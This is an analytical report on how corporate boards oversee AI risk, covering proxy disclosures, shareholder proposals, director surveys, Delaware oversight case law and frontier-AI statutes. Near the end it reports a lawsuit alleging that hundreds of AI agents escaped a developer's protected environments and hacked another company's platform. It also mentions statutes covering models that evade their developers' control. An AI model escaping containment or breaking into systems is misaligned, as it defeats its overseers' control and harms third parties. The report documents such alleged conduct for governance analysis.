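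According to Chen's summary of its 2026 proxy statement, the waste collection company Republic Services held a "deep dive" that year to teach its directors how it uses AI. The statement also described a chain of responsibility from an AI governance team through an investment committee to the board. Because the session was about the company's own use of AI, it may not have covered an upheaval caused by other people's use of it.

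Wenger judged Lockheed's disclosure exceptional in every area that Glass Lewis assessed: board oversight, directors' skills and training, an AI policy, and the discussion of risks and how the company reduces them. Wenger also checked whether shareholders had submitted AI proposals. A company can therefore earn top marks without telling investors how often the board hears about AI, what would trigger an urgent meeting, or how it would cope with a disaster.

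### What investors and proxy advisers expect

Investors want more disclosure about AI oversight than most companies provide. In Glass Lewis's surveys, reported by Wenger, 65% of US investors thought every company should clearly disclose how its board oversees AI, and 49% wanted the duty written into a charter or similar document. EY found that investors also want to know who briefs the board on AI and how often, which few companies disclose.

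RadarFirst's *What BlackRock and Glass Lewis Expect from Boards on AI*, an article by a software vendor, reports that from 2026 Glass Lewis, ISS and the fund manager BlackRock expect proxy statements to show how boards oversee AI. This expectation puts little pressure on directors unless investors vote against those who ignore it, and it is unclear whether they will. In Glass Lewis's surveys, 67% of US investors judged AI issues case by case, and 29% had no benchmark or voting policy for them.

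Shareholders did not broadly oppose directors in the 2026 votes. Henderson and Smith found that the chairs of audit, risk and technology committees averaged 97% support, slightly above the 96% average for all directors. A director who oversees AI badly would probably lose votes after a visible failure, but a catastrophe is the failure investors would most want the board to prevent.

### Shareholder proposals in 2025 and 2026

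Shareholders can also submit a proposal, which the company must print in its proxy statement and put to a vote if it meets the SEC's conditions. Most proposals are requests, so a board may ignore even one that wins. In 2024, shareholders at Netflix and Apple voted on identical proposals for a report on how the company used AI, how the board oversaw that use and what ethical guidelines applied. The proposal won 43.3% of the vote at Netflix and 37.5% at Apple, according to Board Agenda's *US shareholder proposals highlight AI fears* (2024). Support for proposals about AI has fallen since then.

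Investors had filed 18 AI proposals for the year by 30 June 2026, and 13 reached a ballot, according to Mishra's report for ISS, *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus* (2026). Average support was 7.8%, down from 10.4% a year earlier. Most AI proposals go to Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, where Glass Lewis found that average support fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026.

At Alphabet and Meta, these figures understate support among ordinary investors. The founders hold special shares with ten votes each, which gave them 52.9% of the votes at Alphabet and 60.8% at Meta in 2026. The last column excludes those votes, assuming that the founders opposed every proposal and that all shares were voted.

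| Proposal | 2025 | 2026 | 2026, without the founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon: meeting climate targets despite AI's energy use | 20.1% | 18.4% | – |
| Alphabet: risks from the data used to build AI | 12.4% | 12.3% | 26% |
| Meta: risks from the data used to build AI | 9.9% | 10.2% | 26% |
| Alphabet: meeting climate targets despite AI's energy use | – | 7.4% | 16% |
| Meta: meeting climate targets despite AI's energy use | – | 6.9% | 18% |
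| Alphabet: formal oversight of AI by the audit committee | – | 3.7% | 8% |

The last proposal, which most directly concerns who is responsible for AI risk, was for Alphabet to write AI oversight into its audit committee's charter and have the committee discuss significant matters with the full board. SHARE argued that dividing AI oversight among several committees without mentioning it in their charters "diffuses accountability", and that shareholders had no assurance that the board had defined ways to escalate AI risks. Alphabet replied that broad charters let committees stay "nimble and flexible".

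About half of the investors in Glass Lewis's survey wanted AI oversight in a charter or similar document, but only about 8% of the votes outside the founders' control supported this proposal. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since a survey may count small and large funds equally while votes are weighted by shares owned. Investors may also support a principle but object to a particular remedy. Glass Lewis suggested that investors hesitate to overrule a board unless the proposal identifies a clear problem and a sensible solution, and that some may have worried about the audit committee's workload.

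The proposal might not have brought a catastrophic risk to the board either. Its text, in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, is about human rights, regulation and lawsuits. It warns of "new unforeseen risks" to billions of people's rights, which could include a disaster but does not specify one.

The published lists of shareholder proposal topics also omit catastrophe. *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* (Mishra, 2025) lists 13 of the subjects that investors had raised, including child safety, surveillance, misinformation and automation. The closest to catastrophe is "weapons development". For 2026, ISS listed data centres, privacy, misinformation and the workforce, and *2026 Shareholder Proposal Trends* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) gives a similar list that adds board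 oversight. A proposal on one of these topics could still have mentioned a loss of control, but investors evidently did not pursue it as a separate subject.

Some investors use the language of catastrophe. A proposal about misinformation at Alphabet, published by the shareholder coalition ICCR, warned of an "existential threat", but the threat was to generative AI as a technology. SOC Investment Group's *Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that even the leading developers see "significant, and perhaps existential, risks to society". Yet in its proposals for 2027 at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, the group asks what return the companies earn on their AI spending.

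These choices make sense for an investor who wants votes. Mishra observed that shareholders still support proposals about identifiable risks to the specific company. A proposal about human extinction would be hard to fit to that standard, much as a generic warning is under the SEC's rules on risk factors. Proposals about more immediate harms also fail. In June 2026, Walmart's shareholders rejected one about AI's effects on workers' well-being, according to Reuters' *Walmart investors reject AI workplace report* (2026).

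Investors may soon lose this route altogether. On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed abolishing Rule 14a-8, which requires companies to include qualifying shareholder proposals in their proxy statements (McRitchie, 2026, *Lobby Day*). McRitchie, who opposes the change, reports that the SEC considers the rule beyond its legal authority and expects abolition to save about $39.6 million a year, but that it did not estimate the rule's benefits in dollars. Without the rule, state law and company bylaws would determine what shareholders could propose. According to Law360's *Investors Wary Of State Shareholder Proposal Retrenchment*, investor advocates fear a "race to the bottom" among the states. The SEC could take its final vote early enough for the four companies to leave SOC's proposals off their ballots at the 2027 annual meetings.

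## What directors and company lawyers say in surveys

Company filings rarely reveal what managers tell directors about AI or how well directors understand it, but accounting firms, consultancies and software vendors regularly ask directors about both. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey*, which covers about 600 directors of US public companies, 71% thought their board needed stronger AI skills to oversee the company effectively.

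### What boards know and hear about AI

PwC asked directors to choose up to three skills that their board as a whole needed to strengthen, and 71% chose AI skills. The wording implies that something needs strengthening, so the 71% measures how many directors see a gap in AI skills but not how large they think it is.

Few boards seem to be recruiting to close the gap. Only 27% of directors rated specialized expertise, such as knowledge of AI or cybersecurity, as very important in a new colleague, while 81% said the same of fitting the board's culture. Fifty-five percent wanted at least one fellow director replaced. Of those who gave reasons, 39% cited insufficient expertise, up from 21% in 2025. But only 36% of the directors who wanted a replacement said their board considered skill gaps when planning who would join next. This is consistent with proxy statements, where most newly advertised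 AI experience belongs to existing directors.

Boards also receive weak information. *Boards put AI investments at risk due to lack of knowledge* (Hodge, 2026) reports PwC's findings that directors don't think highly of the information behind their companies' AI strategy and don't understand how the technology works or creates value. A director in this position can't easily tell whether a reassuring presentation is incomplete. In PwC's survey, 81% of directors said their board could challenge managers on strategy more effectively.

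*Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026) reports on a survey by the consulting firm Protiviti and BoardProspects. They found that companies whose boards regularly discuss AI earn higher returns on it. The discussions may improve the returns, but companies with successful AI projects also have more to discuss. Even a board that discusses AI at every meeting could spend the whole time on costs and sales rather than risks.

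PwC asked directors which AI risks concerned them most and let them choose up to three. Cybersecurity, data privacy or intellectual property came first, at 69%, followed by large investments without clear returns, at 44%, and relying on AI so heavily that human judgement weakens, at 35%. The last is the closest of the three to a loss of control, but it concerns people who trust AI too much, not a system that resists correction.

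The insurance broker WTW found similar concerns. In its *Global Directors' and Officers' Survey Report 2026*, Ruiz (2026) attributes the rise of AI on board agendas to errors, fraud and weak governance, and adds that many boards lack the skills and insurance they would need. According to Deloitte's *Board governance of human capital in the age of AI*, boards often oversee the workforce and changes in technology separately. This separation could leave an upheaval in the labour market without clear oversight.

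Another Protiviti survey, run with North Carolina State University, covered both directors and the staff who report to them. *Executive Perspectives on Top Risks and Opportunities* (2026) reports answers from 1,540 people, collected in September and October 2025. Each chose three priorities from a list of 14 AI issues. Among chief audit executives, 42% chose a lack of governance and accountability for AI, compared with 30% of chief risk officers and only 17% of directors. Chief audit executives may have chosen it because finding such problems is their job. The gap could also mean that their concerns are weakened before they reach the board. Directors were more optimistic than most executives about revenue, and Protiviti suggests that this may be because boards get "summarized, high-level reports that emphasize strategic wins and growth initiatives".

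### What company lawyers report

In-house lawyers see some of the material that managers summarize for the board. In November 2026, Diligent Institute, the research arm of a company that sells software to boards, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini published a survey of about 200 general counsel and other senior legal executives. *AI adoption outpaces governance, legal leaders warn* (Sugue, 2026) reports that respondents rated their boards' readiness to oversee AI risk at 2.9 out of 5 on average. Many chose the midpoint, a cautious answer from people who may have to work with the board.

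The answers about procedures are more informative because they are about facts. Some 41% of the lawyers said their organization did not yet have a basic framework for governing AI; 14% had no formal approach, and 27% were still writing their policies. Without a framework, staff may not know which AI problems to escalate or to whom.

Only 23% of respondents said their legal team regularly briefed the board or senior leadership on AI risks, although 67% said it checked AI vendors and handled questions of privacy, data and intellectual property. The share whose legal team regularly briefs the board itself may be lower than 23%, because the question also counted briefings to executives. Boards may still hear about AI from IT, security and data staff, who oversee it more often than legal teams do.

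### Incidents that reach the top

In September 2026, IBM surveyed 3,221 executives in eight European and Middle Eastern countries, all from companies with at least 1,000 employees. Eighty percent said that an AI incident had reached the board or top executives within the past year, according to *AI 사고는 이사회까지 갔는데⋯거버넌스 바꾼 기업은 40%* (최, 2026), an article on a South Korean news site. Incidents included malfunctioning AI agents, exposed data, wrong decisions and security breaches. Among companies that had an incident, 40% changed their AI policies or controls afterwards.

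The 80% figure is far higher than anything in public documents, and UK annual reports hardly ever mention a past AI incident. Most of the incidents IBM counted were probably too small to matter to investors. IBM included an incident even if only one senior executive heard of it, so the figure cannot show how many boards did. It does support Jaworski and Sutton's view that annual reports are a poor guide to how often AI causes harm.

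A company that changed nothing after an incident did not necessarily neglect it, since an exposed file may need only a corrected setting. IBM's figures would be more useful if they separated minor faults from near-disasters, because a board that ignored near-disasters would miss its best warning of more serious incidents.

In IBM's survey, 98% of respondents also said that their company had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level, and 26% said it had a board committee for AI alone. But they disagreed about who should be held responsible if an AI agent caused harm. The most common choice, the chief information or technology officer, got only 17%. The 98% figure therefore probably overstates how many companies have made someone responsible for the risk in practice.

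When companies adopt AI faster than they can build controls for it, 56% of respondents would continue within set risk limits and 33% would wait. Risk limits work for losses that a company can measure and absorb, but they would give little protection against a failure that was severe the first time it happened.

All these answers are about escalation after an event. The bookkeeping company's analyst wants her board to act on something that hasn't happened, so IBM's survey would not cover her memo, whether or not it reached the directors.

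### Where AI ranks among other risks

Executives have quickly moved AI up their lists of risks. Lewis Silkin's *Executive perspectives on top risks* (2023), a law firm's summary of Protiviti's early 2023 survey, mentions AI mainly as a reason to retrain employees over the next decade. "Emergence of new risks from implementing AI" ranked tenth in the 2025 edition of Protiviti's survey and sixth in the 2026 edition. It ranked second, behind cyber threats, in Protiviti's *2027 Executive Perspectives on Top Risks and Opportunities*, based on responses from 1,330 directors and executives in June and July 2026.

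Other polls show a similar rise. The insurer Allianz (2026) reported that AI climbed from tenth to second in its yearly ranking of business risks, with 32% of respondents naming it. AI entered Risk.net's poll on operational risks, *Top 10 op risks 2026* (2026), in fifth place.

| Survey | Period in question | AI's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Protiviti, autumn 2025 | Next two to three years | 6th of 28 |
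| Protiviti, autumn 2025 | Next ten years | 3rd of 12 |
| Protiviti, summer 2026 | Next two to three years | 2nd |
| Allianz, January 2026 | 2026 | 2nd |
| *Top 10 op risks 2026* | 2026 | 5th |
| Diligent and Wilson Sonsini, November 2026 | Present | 2nd |

The exact ranks are less informative than they seem because the scores are so close. In Protiviti's 2026 edition, respondents scored each near-term risk from 1 ("no impact at all") to 5 ("extensive impact"). AI averaged 3.04, only 0.02 below the risk in third place. Among the company lawyers, AI led cyber threats by 49% to 47%, a gap well within the margin of error for a sample of 200.

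The lawyers' answers also changed sharply from one quarter to the next. The share who named geopolitical conflict as a leading risk fell from 52% to 26%, while the share who named AI rose from 39% to 49%. Either different lawyers answered each time or the same lawyers were reacting to the news. Few respondents in such a poll would name a danger that stays equally likely for years and produces no headlines.

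Directors do not always put AI risk first. *Boards prioritize strategic execution, technology and people heading into 2026* (2025), from the National Association of Corporate Directors, found that members' top concern was economic volatility. Eleven months later, directors surveyed by the accounting firm BDO said the biggest challenge they expected to face was keeping pace with AI and other new technologies (Jaeger, *BDO 2026 Board Survey*, 2026). That is partly a worry about adopting AI too slowly, which pushes a board in the opposite direction from a worry about AI's dangers.

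### What the questionnaires leave out

Protiviti's 2026 edition lists the 28 near-term risks, 14 AI issues and 12 themes for the next ten years that respondents could choose from. None of these 54 options is loss of control over AI, mass harm from AI or an economy-wide upheaval caused by AI.

The researchers did include some disasters and remote possibilities. The near-term list has terrorism and "catastrophic natural disasters", and the ten-year list has quantum computing and the decline of the US dollar, which only 3% and 2% of respondents chose. A danger missing from the near-term list could not easily appear on the ten-year list, because the researchers based the ten-year themes on the same 28 risks.

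Protiviti nevertheless concludes that executives put "execution risks first and existential risks second". The survey cannot support this, because respondents could not choose an existential risk from AI. The report also uses "existential" more loosely, applying it to cyber threats and describing small companies' fear of falling behind competitors as "existential urgency". A director who read the conclusion quickly might think that 1,540 peers had considered an AI catastrophe and judged it less pressing than staff training.

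Some options come closer to describing a transformative risk. "AI's disruptive impact on our business model" was a priority for 18%. The "rapid speed of disruptive innovations" rose from 12th among near-term risks in the 2026 edition to fifth in the 2027 edition, so more executives may now expect the kind of trouble the analyst describes. But someone who expected an economy-wide upheaval could only have shown it by giving "economic conditions" a high score, which would look the same as a worry about inflation.

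The list of answers a survey offers can strongly affect its results. In Risk.net's 2025 poll, AI appeared only in a handful of write-in answers, and a year later it ranked fifth as its own category. Concern about AI grew over that year, but people also tend to choose from the answers they are given. Executives do choose catastrophes when they are listed and relevant to their business. Natural disasters came last of the 28 risks overall, but energy companies and utilities, whose power lines and plants are exposed to storms, ranked them third.

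Adding AI catastrophe to the list would not be enough, because average scores hide a worried minority. Suppose 10% of respondents gave it a 5 and everyone else gave it a 1. The average would be 1.4, far below the 2.55 that put natural disasters last. To reach 2.55, about 39% would have to give it a 5 if everyone else gave it a 1. The scale also combines likelihood and damage into one rating of "impact", so it cannot produce the estimate that a board needs.

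IBM asked executives who should be liable if an AI system caused serious harm. 20% wanted the company using the system and its supplier to share liability in proportion, while 19% thought this needed regulation that does not yet exist. Asked what they needed before using more AI agents, 29% chose the power to stop all of them at once across the company. This is a practical safeguard against a limited loss of control, but it depends on the agents running on the company's own systems and stopping when told to.

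A more useful survey would ask directors roughly how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe within ten years and, separately, how likely it is to make their company's plans useless. It would then ask which executive is responsible for preparing for these outcomes and what the board last decided about them. Learning that a director could not answer would be as informative as getting an answer.

### Sponsors, samples and self-assessment

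Most of the surveys' sponsors sell products or services to worried boards. PwC, BDO and Protiviti sell advice, Diligent sells software, IBM sells AI agents and tools to control them, and Allianz and WTW sell or arrange insurance. They benefit when directors feel unprepared for AI, so they have a reason to ask questions that reveal gaps and to headline the largest ones. This incentive may also help explain why catastrophe is missing from the surveys, since a consultancy has little to offer a board that fears an AI takeover.

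Directors also choose whether to respond, and those who answer questions about AI probably think about it more than those who don't, which would make boards as a whole look better informed than they are. Many surveys described as surveys of boards include few directors. Only 94 of the 1,540 people in Protiviti's 2026 edition, or 6%, answered as board members. Protiviti's *Near-Term Risks and Opportunities* (2025) notes that many of the 62 chief executives in the sample probably sit on boards too, but counting all of them would raise the share only to 10%. If 17% of 94 directors gave a particular answer, the share among directors in general could easily be anywhere from 9% to 25%.

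The mix of respondents can also change a ranking. New risks from AI ranked first in Australia and New Zealand, where 57% of the 76 respondents worked in government and 26% in mining. Only 28% of the company lawyers, about 56 people, worked for publicly held companies, so the lawyers' answers cannot be compared directly with figures from annual reports and proxy statements.

Directors have a reason to rate their own boards generously, which makes their admissions about AI skills more believable. Executives' ratings provide a partial check. In PwC's *Board effectiveness* (2026), a survey with The Conference Board, 41% of executives rated their board as excellent or good, up from 35% a year earlier and 29% in 2021, but most still gave a lower rating. Cooley's *Board Effectiveness Requires Shared Accountability With Management* notes that executives who regularly attend board meetings were far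 more positive than others. These executives have watched the board work, but they also helped prepare the material it was given. PwC's report also holds managers responsible and calls on them to give boards clearer information and involve them earlier.

Business schools depend less on selling services to boards, though they do sell courses to directors. In 2026 IESE, a Spanish business school, asked directors about replacing the chief executive. Of those surveyed, 67% cited a lack of urgency as a shortcoming and 54% cited having no clear process. Every board will eventually have to replace its chief executive, and planning for it requires no understanding of new technology. Boards that put off this planning are unlikely to plan unprompted for an event that many directors consider remote.

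## What law and guidance require of boards

About two thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law sets the duties of most large US companies' boards. Its oversight duty requires directors to set up a reporting system for central risks and respond to warnings. Judges have enforced this duty far more readily when a company broke a law than when it misjudged a business risk. The duty may therefore not cover a catastrophic AI risk that a company can take without breaking the law. California, New York and the EU have now passed statutes that cover such risks, but they apply only to companies that build the most capable models.

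### The oversight duty

In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors with no cause for suspicion did not have to run "a corporate system of espionage" to uncover wrongdoing. The Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, took a stricter view in its 1996 *Caremark* decision. Employees of Caremark, a healthcare company, had allegedly broken a federal law on payments for patient referrals, and shareholders blamed the directors for not knowing. The court wrote that directors could be liable for an "utter failure" to try to set up a reasonable reporting system.

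The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this standard in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors breach their duty of oversight if they set up no reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore it. In both cases they must have known they were not doing their job, which courts treat as bad faith, so carelessness is not enough. Delaware also lets companies exempt directors from damages for careless decisions, but not for bad faith.

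Shareholders enforce the duty through derivative suits, in which they sue on the company's behalf and any money goes to the company. The board normally decides whether the company sues anyone, so shareholders must first show that too few directors could judge the matter fairly, for example because the directors would probably be liable themselves. Showing this requires specific facts, which shareholders usually take from minutes and board papers obtained from the company. Most oversight suits fail at this stage. The *Caremark* court called an oversight claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

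### Contaminated ice cream and unsafe aircraft

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a suit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, a company that made almost nothing but ice cream. Inspectors had reported unsanitary conditions at its plants since 2009, and the company had five positive tests for listeria, a dangerous bacterium, in 2013 and ten in 2014. Managers received the results, but they do not appear in the board's minutes. The only reference to sanitation in the 2014 minutes is a note that an outside audit "went well". The directors first discussed the contamination in February 2015, two days after a recall began. Three people died, and the company laid off more than a third of its staff.

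Blue Bell's board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule that managers must report on it. The directors replied that the company had safety manuals, the government inspected its plants and managers regularly told them about operations. Chief Justice Strine answered that this showed only what managers did. Managers at any company mention operations at almost every board meeting, so if that were enough, the board's duty of oversight would mean nothing. Food safety was "mission critical" for Blue Bell, and its board needed its own system for reporting on it.

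The court had to assume at that stage that the shareholder's specific allegations were true. The case reached trial only in 2026. In *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026), Bloomberg Law considered a win for the directors "highly probable", although their testimony about the reporting system had "raised the court's eyebrows". An $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers had gone to trial in July 2025, perhaps the first such trial of a public company's director, according to Yehonatan Shiman on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The parties settled on the second day of the trial.

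Boeing has twice faced shareholder claims over board oversight. In 2021, after two 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, the Delaware Court of Chancery found that shareholders had adequately alleged that the board had no reporting system of its own for aircraft safety and did not respond properly to red flags such as press reports about the crashes (A&O Shearman, *Delaware Court Of Chancery Upholds Alleged Safety-Related Caremark Claims*, 2021). The shareholders also alleged that the board had focused too much on rapid production. The case settled for $237.5 million, JD Supra reported.

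In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off another Boeing jet at 15,000 feet, and shareholders sued again. The same judge, Morgan Zurn, dismissed this case. According to Nelles, Traps and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, the board and its committees had received detailed reports on safety and manufacturing, along with management's responses. The shareholders argued that the number of updates on manufacturing risks was itself a warning, but Zurn agreed with Boeing that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". Nelles and two of the co-authors are partners at the firm that defended Boeing, so they have an interest in reading the decision broadly. Even so, the contrast with 2021 is clear enough, because the accident was again a safety failure but this time the board had been told more.

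### Business risk and the Citigroup decision

In 2009 the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed oversight claims against Citigroup's directors. The bank had lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with poor credit, and shareholders argued that the directors had missed the warning signs. The court said the shareholders were really complaining about business decisions that had turned out badly. Under Delaware's business judgment rule, judges do not second-guess such decisions if the directors were loyal, informed and rational.

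Part of the court's reasoning gives directors a stronger defence the rarer the event is. The court wrote that directors might have assessed a risk correctly and been "unlucky" because a huge loss with a very small probability happened. A judge looking back can hardly tell this from a bad assessment. If a company's technology causes a disaster, for example, a judge can learn little from that one event about whether the chance beforehand was 0.5% or 5%, and people who know the outcome tend to exaggerate how predictable it was.

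The law firm Richards, Layton & Finger described *In re Citigroup* (2009) as both a birth announcement and an obituary for claims that a board failed to oversee business risk. The court acknowledged for the first time that the oversight duty extends to business risk, but made such claims even harder to win than ordinary oversight claims.

| Decision | Danger | What the board had in place | Oversight claim |
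|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup, 2009 | Mortgage losses | Procedures and controls for risk | Dismissed |
| General Motors, 2015 | Car safety | A system for reporting risk to the board | Dismissed |
| Blue Bell, 2019 | Food safety | Allegedly nothing | Went ahead |
| Boeing, 2021 | Aircraft safety | Allegedly no board-level safety reporting | Went ahead, then settled |
| Boeing, 2026 | Aircraft safety | Detailed reports to the board and committees | Dismissed |

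The table suggests that Citigroup is weaker evidence about business risk than it first appears. Citigroup's shareholders did not dispute that the bank had risk controls, and General Motors won dismissal because it too had a reporting system, even though its customers had died. None of these decisions involved the informative case, a company whose board heard nothing about a lawful danger that could destroy it.

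### Whether the duty covers a lawful catastrophe

The bookkeeping software company's directors face little risk of liability under the oversight duty. If AI agents replaced the company's customers, its shareholders would be complaining about a missed business risk, as Citigroup's did. A hospital chain's directors face more risk, because laws on patient safety and medical data apply to the chain. If a cyberattack killed patients and the board had never asked for reports on that danger, the directors would be in the same position as Blue Bell's.

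The hardest case is a frontier developer. Suppose a developer released a model in 2024, when no US law required testing for biological weapons risks, and the model later helped terrorists make such a weapon. Shareholders could argue that safety was as central to this company as it was to Blue Bell. The directors could reply that Blue Bell had broken food safety rules, while their company had broken no rules. Strine wrote mostly about "compliance" and described the duty as covering a company's "central compliance risks".

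Some of the wording in these cases favours the shareholders. Strine also described a duty to monitor a company's "operational viability", and reasoned that Blue Bell could thrive only if customers trusted its product to be safe. In Nelles and colleagues' account of the 2026 Boeing decision, directors act in bad faith if they knowingly cause the company to break the law or if they consciously disregard clear warnings that it is heading for "serious corporate trauma". The second kind of bad faith does not seem to require an illegal act.

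Scholars disagree about how far the duty should go. Stephen Bainbridge, a professor of corporate law, argued in *Caremark and Enterprise Risk Management* (2009) that managing risk differs in degree from complying with the law because it involves deciding which risks to take. Judges who penalized poor risk management would therefore be second-guessing business decisions. In *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value* (2014), John Armour and Jeffrey Gordon argued for stricter liability for directors and officers of banks whose failure could damage the whole economy, because most shareholders own many companies and so lose far more from such a failure than their stake in the bank. The same argument would apply to an AI developer whose model could harm thousands of other companies.

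Pierluigi Matera takes a position between these in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). He argues that AI doesn't change the standard of bad faith, but that directors must set up monitoring for AI when it becomes critical to their company. His examples are mostly about compliance, such as banks that use AI to detect money laundering. The law firm Akin Gump goes further in *Does AI Care About Caremark?*, advising boards to take an "enterprise-level view" of AI risk. It notes that in other fields, directors who stay above a baseline set by rules can expect not to count as "utter failures".

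A developer's board would most likely be legally vulnerable if it had no reporting on catastrophic risk, and well protected if it received reports, discussed them and lawfully went ahead. The duty can force companies to bring warnings to the board, but it has little influence over what the directors decide. It could even encourage directors to collect reports to protect themselves, since the volume of Boeing's paperwork helped it in 2026.

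The duty also protects the company rather than the public. In the earlier example of a $10 billion company whose technology does $50 billion of damage, a derivative suit would concern only the company's own losses, not the other $40 billion. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore weakest for the worst outcomes, and after an existential catastrophe there would be no one to sue.

Matera sees a further problem in companies' growing use of AI to detect risks and filter internal complaints. If such a system discarded the analyst's memo, the directors would not be liable, because they could not have consciously ignored it. They might be liable if they had learned that the system was missing things and had done nothing. He notes that a sudden fall in the number of alerts can itself be a warning, as can a whistleblower complaint the system missed. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026), in *How Del. Courts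 Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, also observe that it is often hard to find out why an AI system behaved as it did, which complicates monitoring and any later investigation.

### Lawsuits over AI in 2026

No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk by May 2026, according to Bongiorno and colleagues. Shareholders have begun to file suits about AI in other courts, but these concern copyright rather than catastrophic risk. The D&O Diary (2026) reported that one shareholder sued Adobe's board in April and another sued Microsoft's directors and officers in June. Both alleged that directors had knowingly allowed the company to infringe copyright when it developed AI.

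On 11 November a shareholder sued 13 directors and officers of Alphabet in a California federal court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026), he alleged that the company had trained its models on pirated works and collected people's voiceprints without the consent Illinois law requires. He wants damages for Alphabet and better oversight of compliance with those laws, but no court has tested his claims.

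Like the Delaware cases, each of these suits starts from a law that the company allegedly broke. They differ from the Blue Bell case, in which directors were accused of knowing too little. The Microsoft shareholder alleged that the directors "received regular reports and approved the key decisions" on AI. Shareholders have a much weaker case when no law mentions the danger.

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under California's law against unfair business practices (Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026)). They allege that in July hundreds of AI agents escaped OpenAI's protected environments and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI did not discover this for days. The nonprofits are not suing as shareholders, and no director is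 a defendant. California's law covers unfair practices as well as unlawful ones, so the nonprofits may not have to prove that a developer broke another law.

The incidents they describe could still matter for directors. A person who intentionally breaks into someone else's computer commits a crime. It is unsettled how far a company is responsible when its model does so unprompted, but a board that hears of repeated break-ins can no longer treat loss of control as a purely theoretical business risk.

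### Statutes for frontier developers

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that does at least one of the following:

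- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 places its main duties on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. The framework must also describe the internal governance practices that ensure staff follow it. Developers choose those practices themselves, and the law does not require the board to approve the framework.

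The law does give directors one direct source of information. Large developers must let employees report catastrophic dangers anonymously, and must share these reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Blue Bell's board had no such channel. If the bookkeeping company's analyst worked for a large frontier developer and her memo were about a catastrophic danger, she could use this process to reach the directors without going through her manager, but they would still be free to do nothing. OpenAI has made further commitments on safety governance in an agreement with California's attorney general, but the agreement doesn't bind other developers.

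New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The version legislators had passed that June set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, but an amendment in early 2026 brought the text close to that of California's SB 53. The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while SB 53 gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" and does not define it by a number of deaths. The risk must be specific to the most capable general-purpose models, be able to spread at scale, and have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' wide use or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses such a risk. Its developer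 must test the model, assess and reduce the risk, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same | Significant impact on the EU market, with no set number |
| Internal governance | Published practices; employees' reports go to directors quarterly | Published practices | Left mostly to a voluntary code |
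| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duties in force since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, contains the most detailed governance instructions. Developers that sign it must assess four systemic risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also divide responsibility for these risks. One way to comply is to have a board committee or an independent body oversee the risks, and to make the executives who run research and products responsible for managing them. Another executive, with no role in that work, monitors the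 risks, and internal or external auditors check the whole process. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

These laws explicitly address catastrophic risk and require developers to do some assessment of it. They also change the position under Delaware law, because a developer that fails to publish a framework, or to follow the one it publishes, now breaks the law on a central safety risk. If its board had no system for learning of such violations, shareholders could compare it to Blue Bell's board. Damages in such a suit could far exceed California's $1 million fine.

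However, the duty would mainly cover compliance, and a developer writes much of its own framework. If a board made sure that staff followed a weak framework, a court would have little reason to object. The two state laws also leave out gradual upheavals, such as AI replacing most office workers within a few years, because there would be no single incident that killed people or damaged property.

### The White House Accord

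Six companies have voluntarily agreed to go further than these statutes require. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The deadlines are for carrying out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the law firm Arnold & Porter describes as a set of voluntary commitments.

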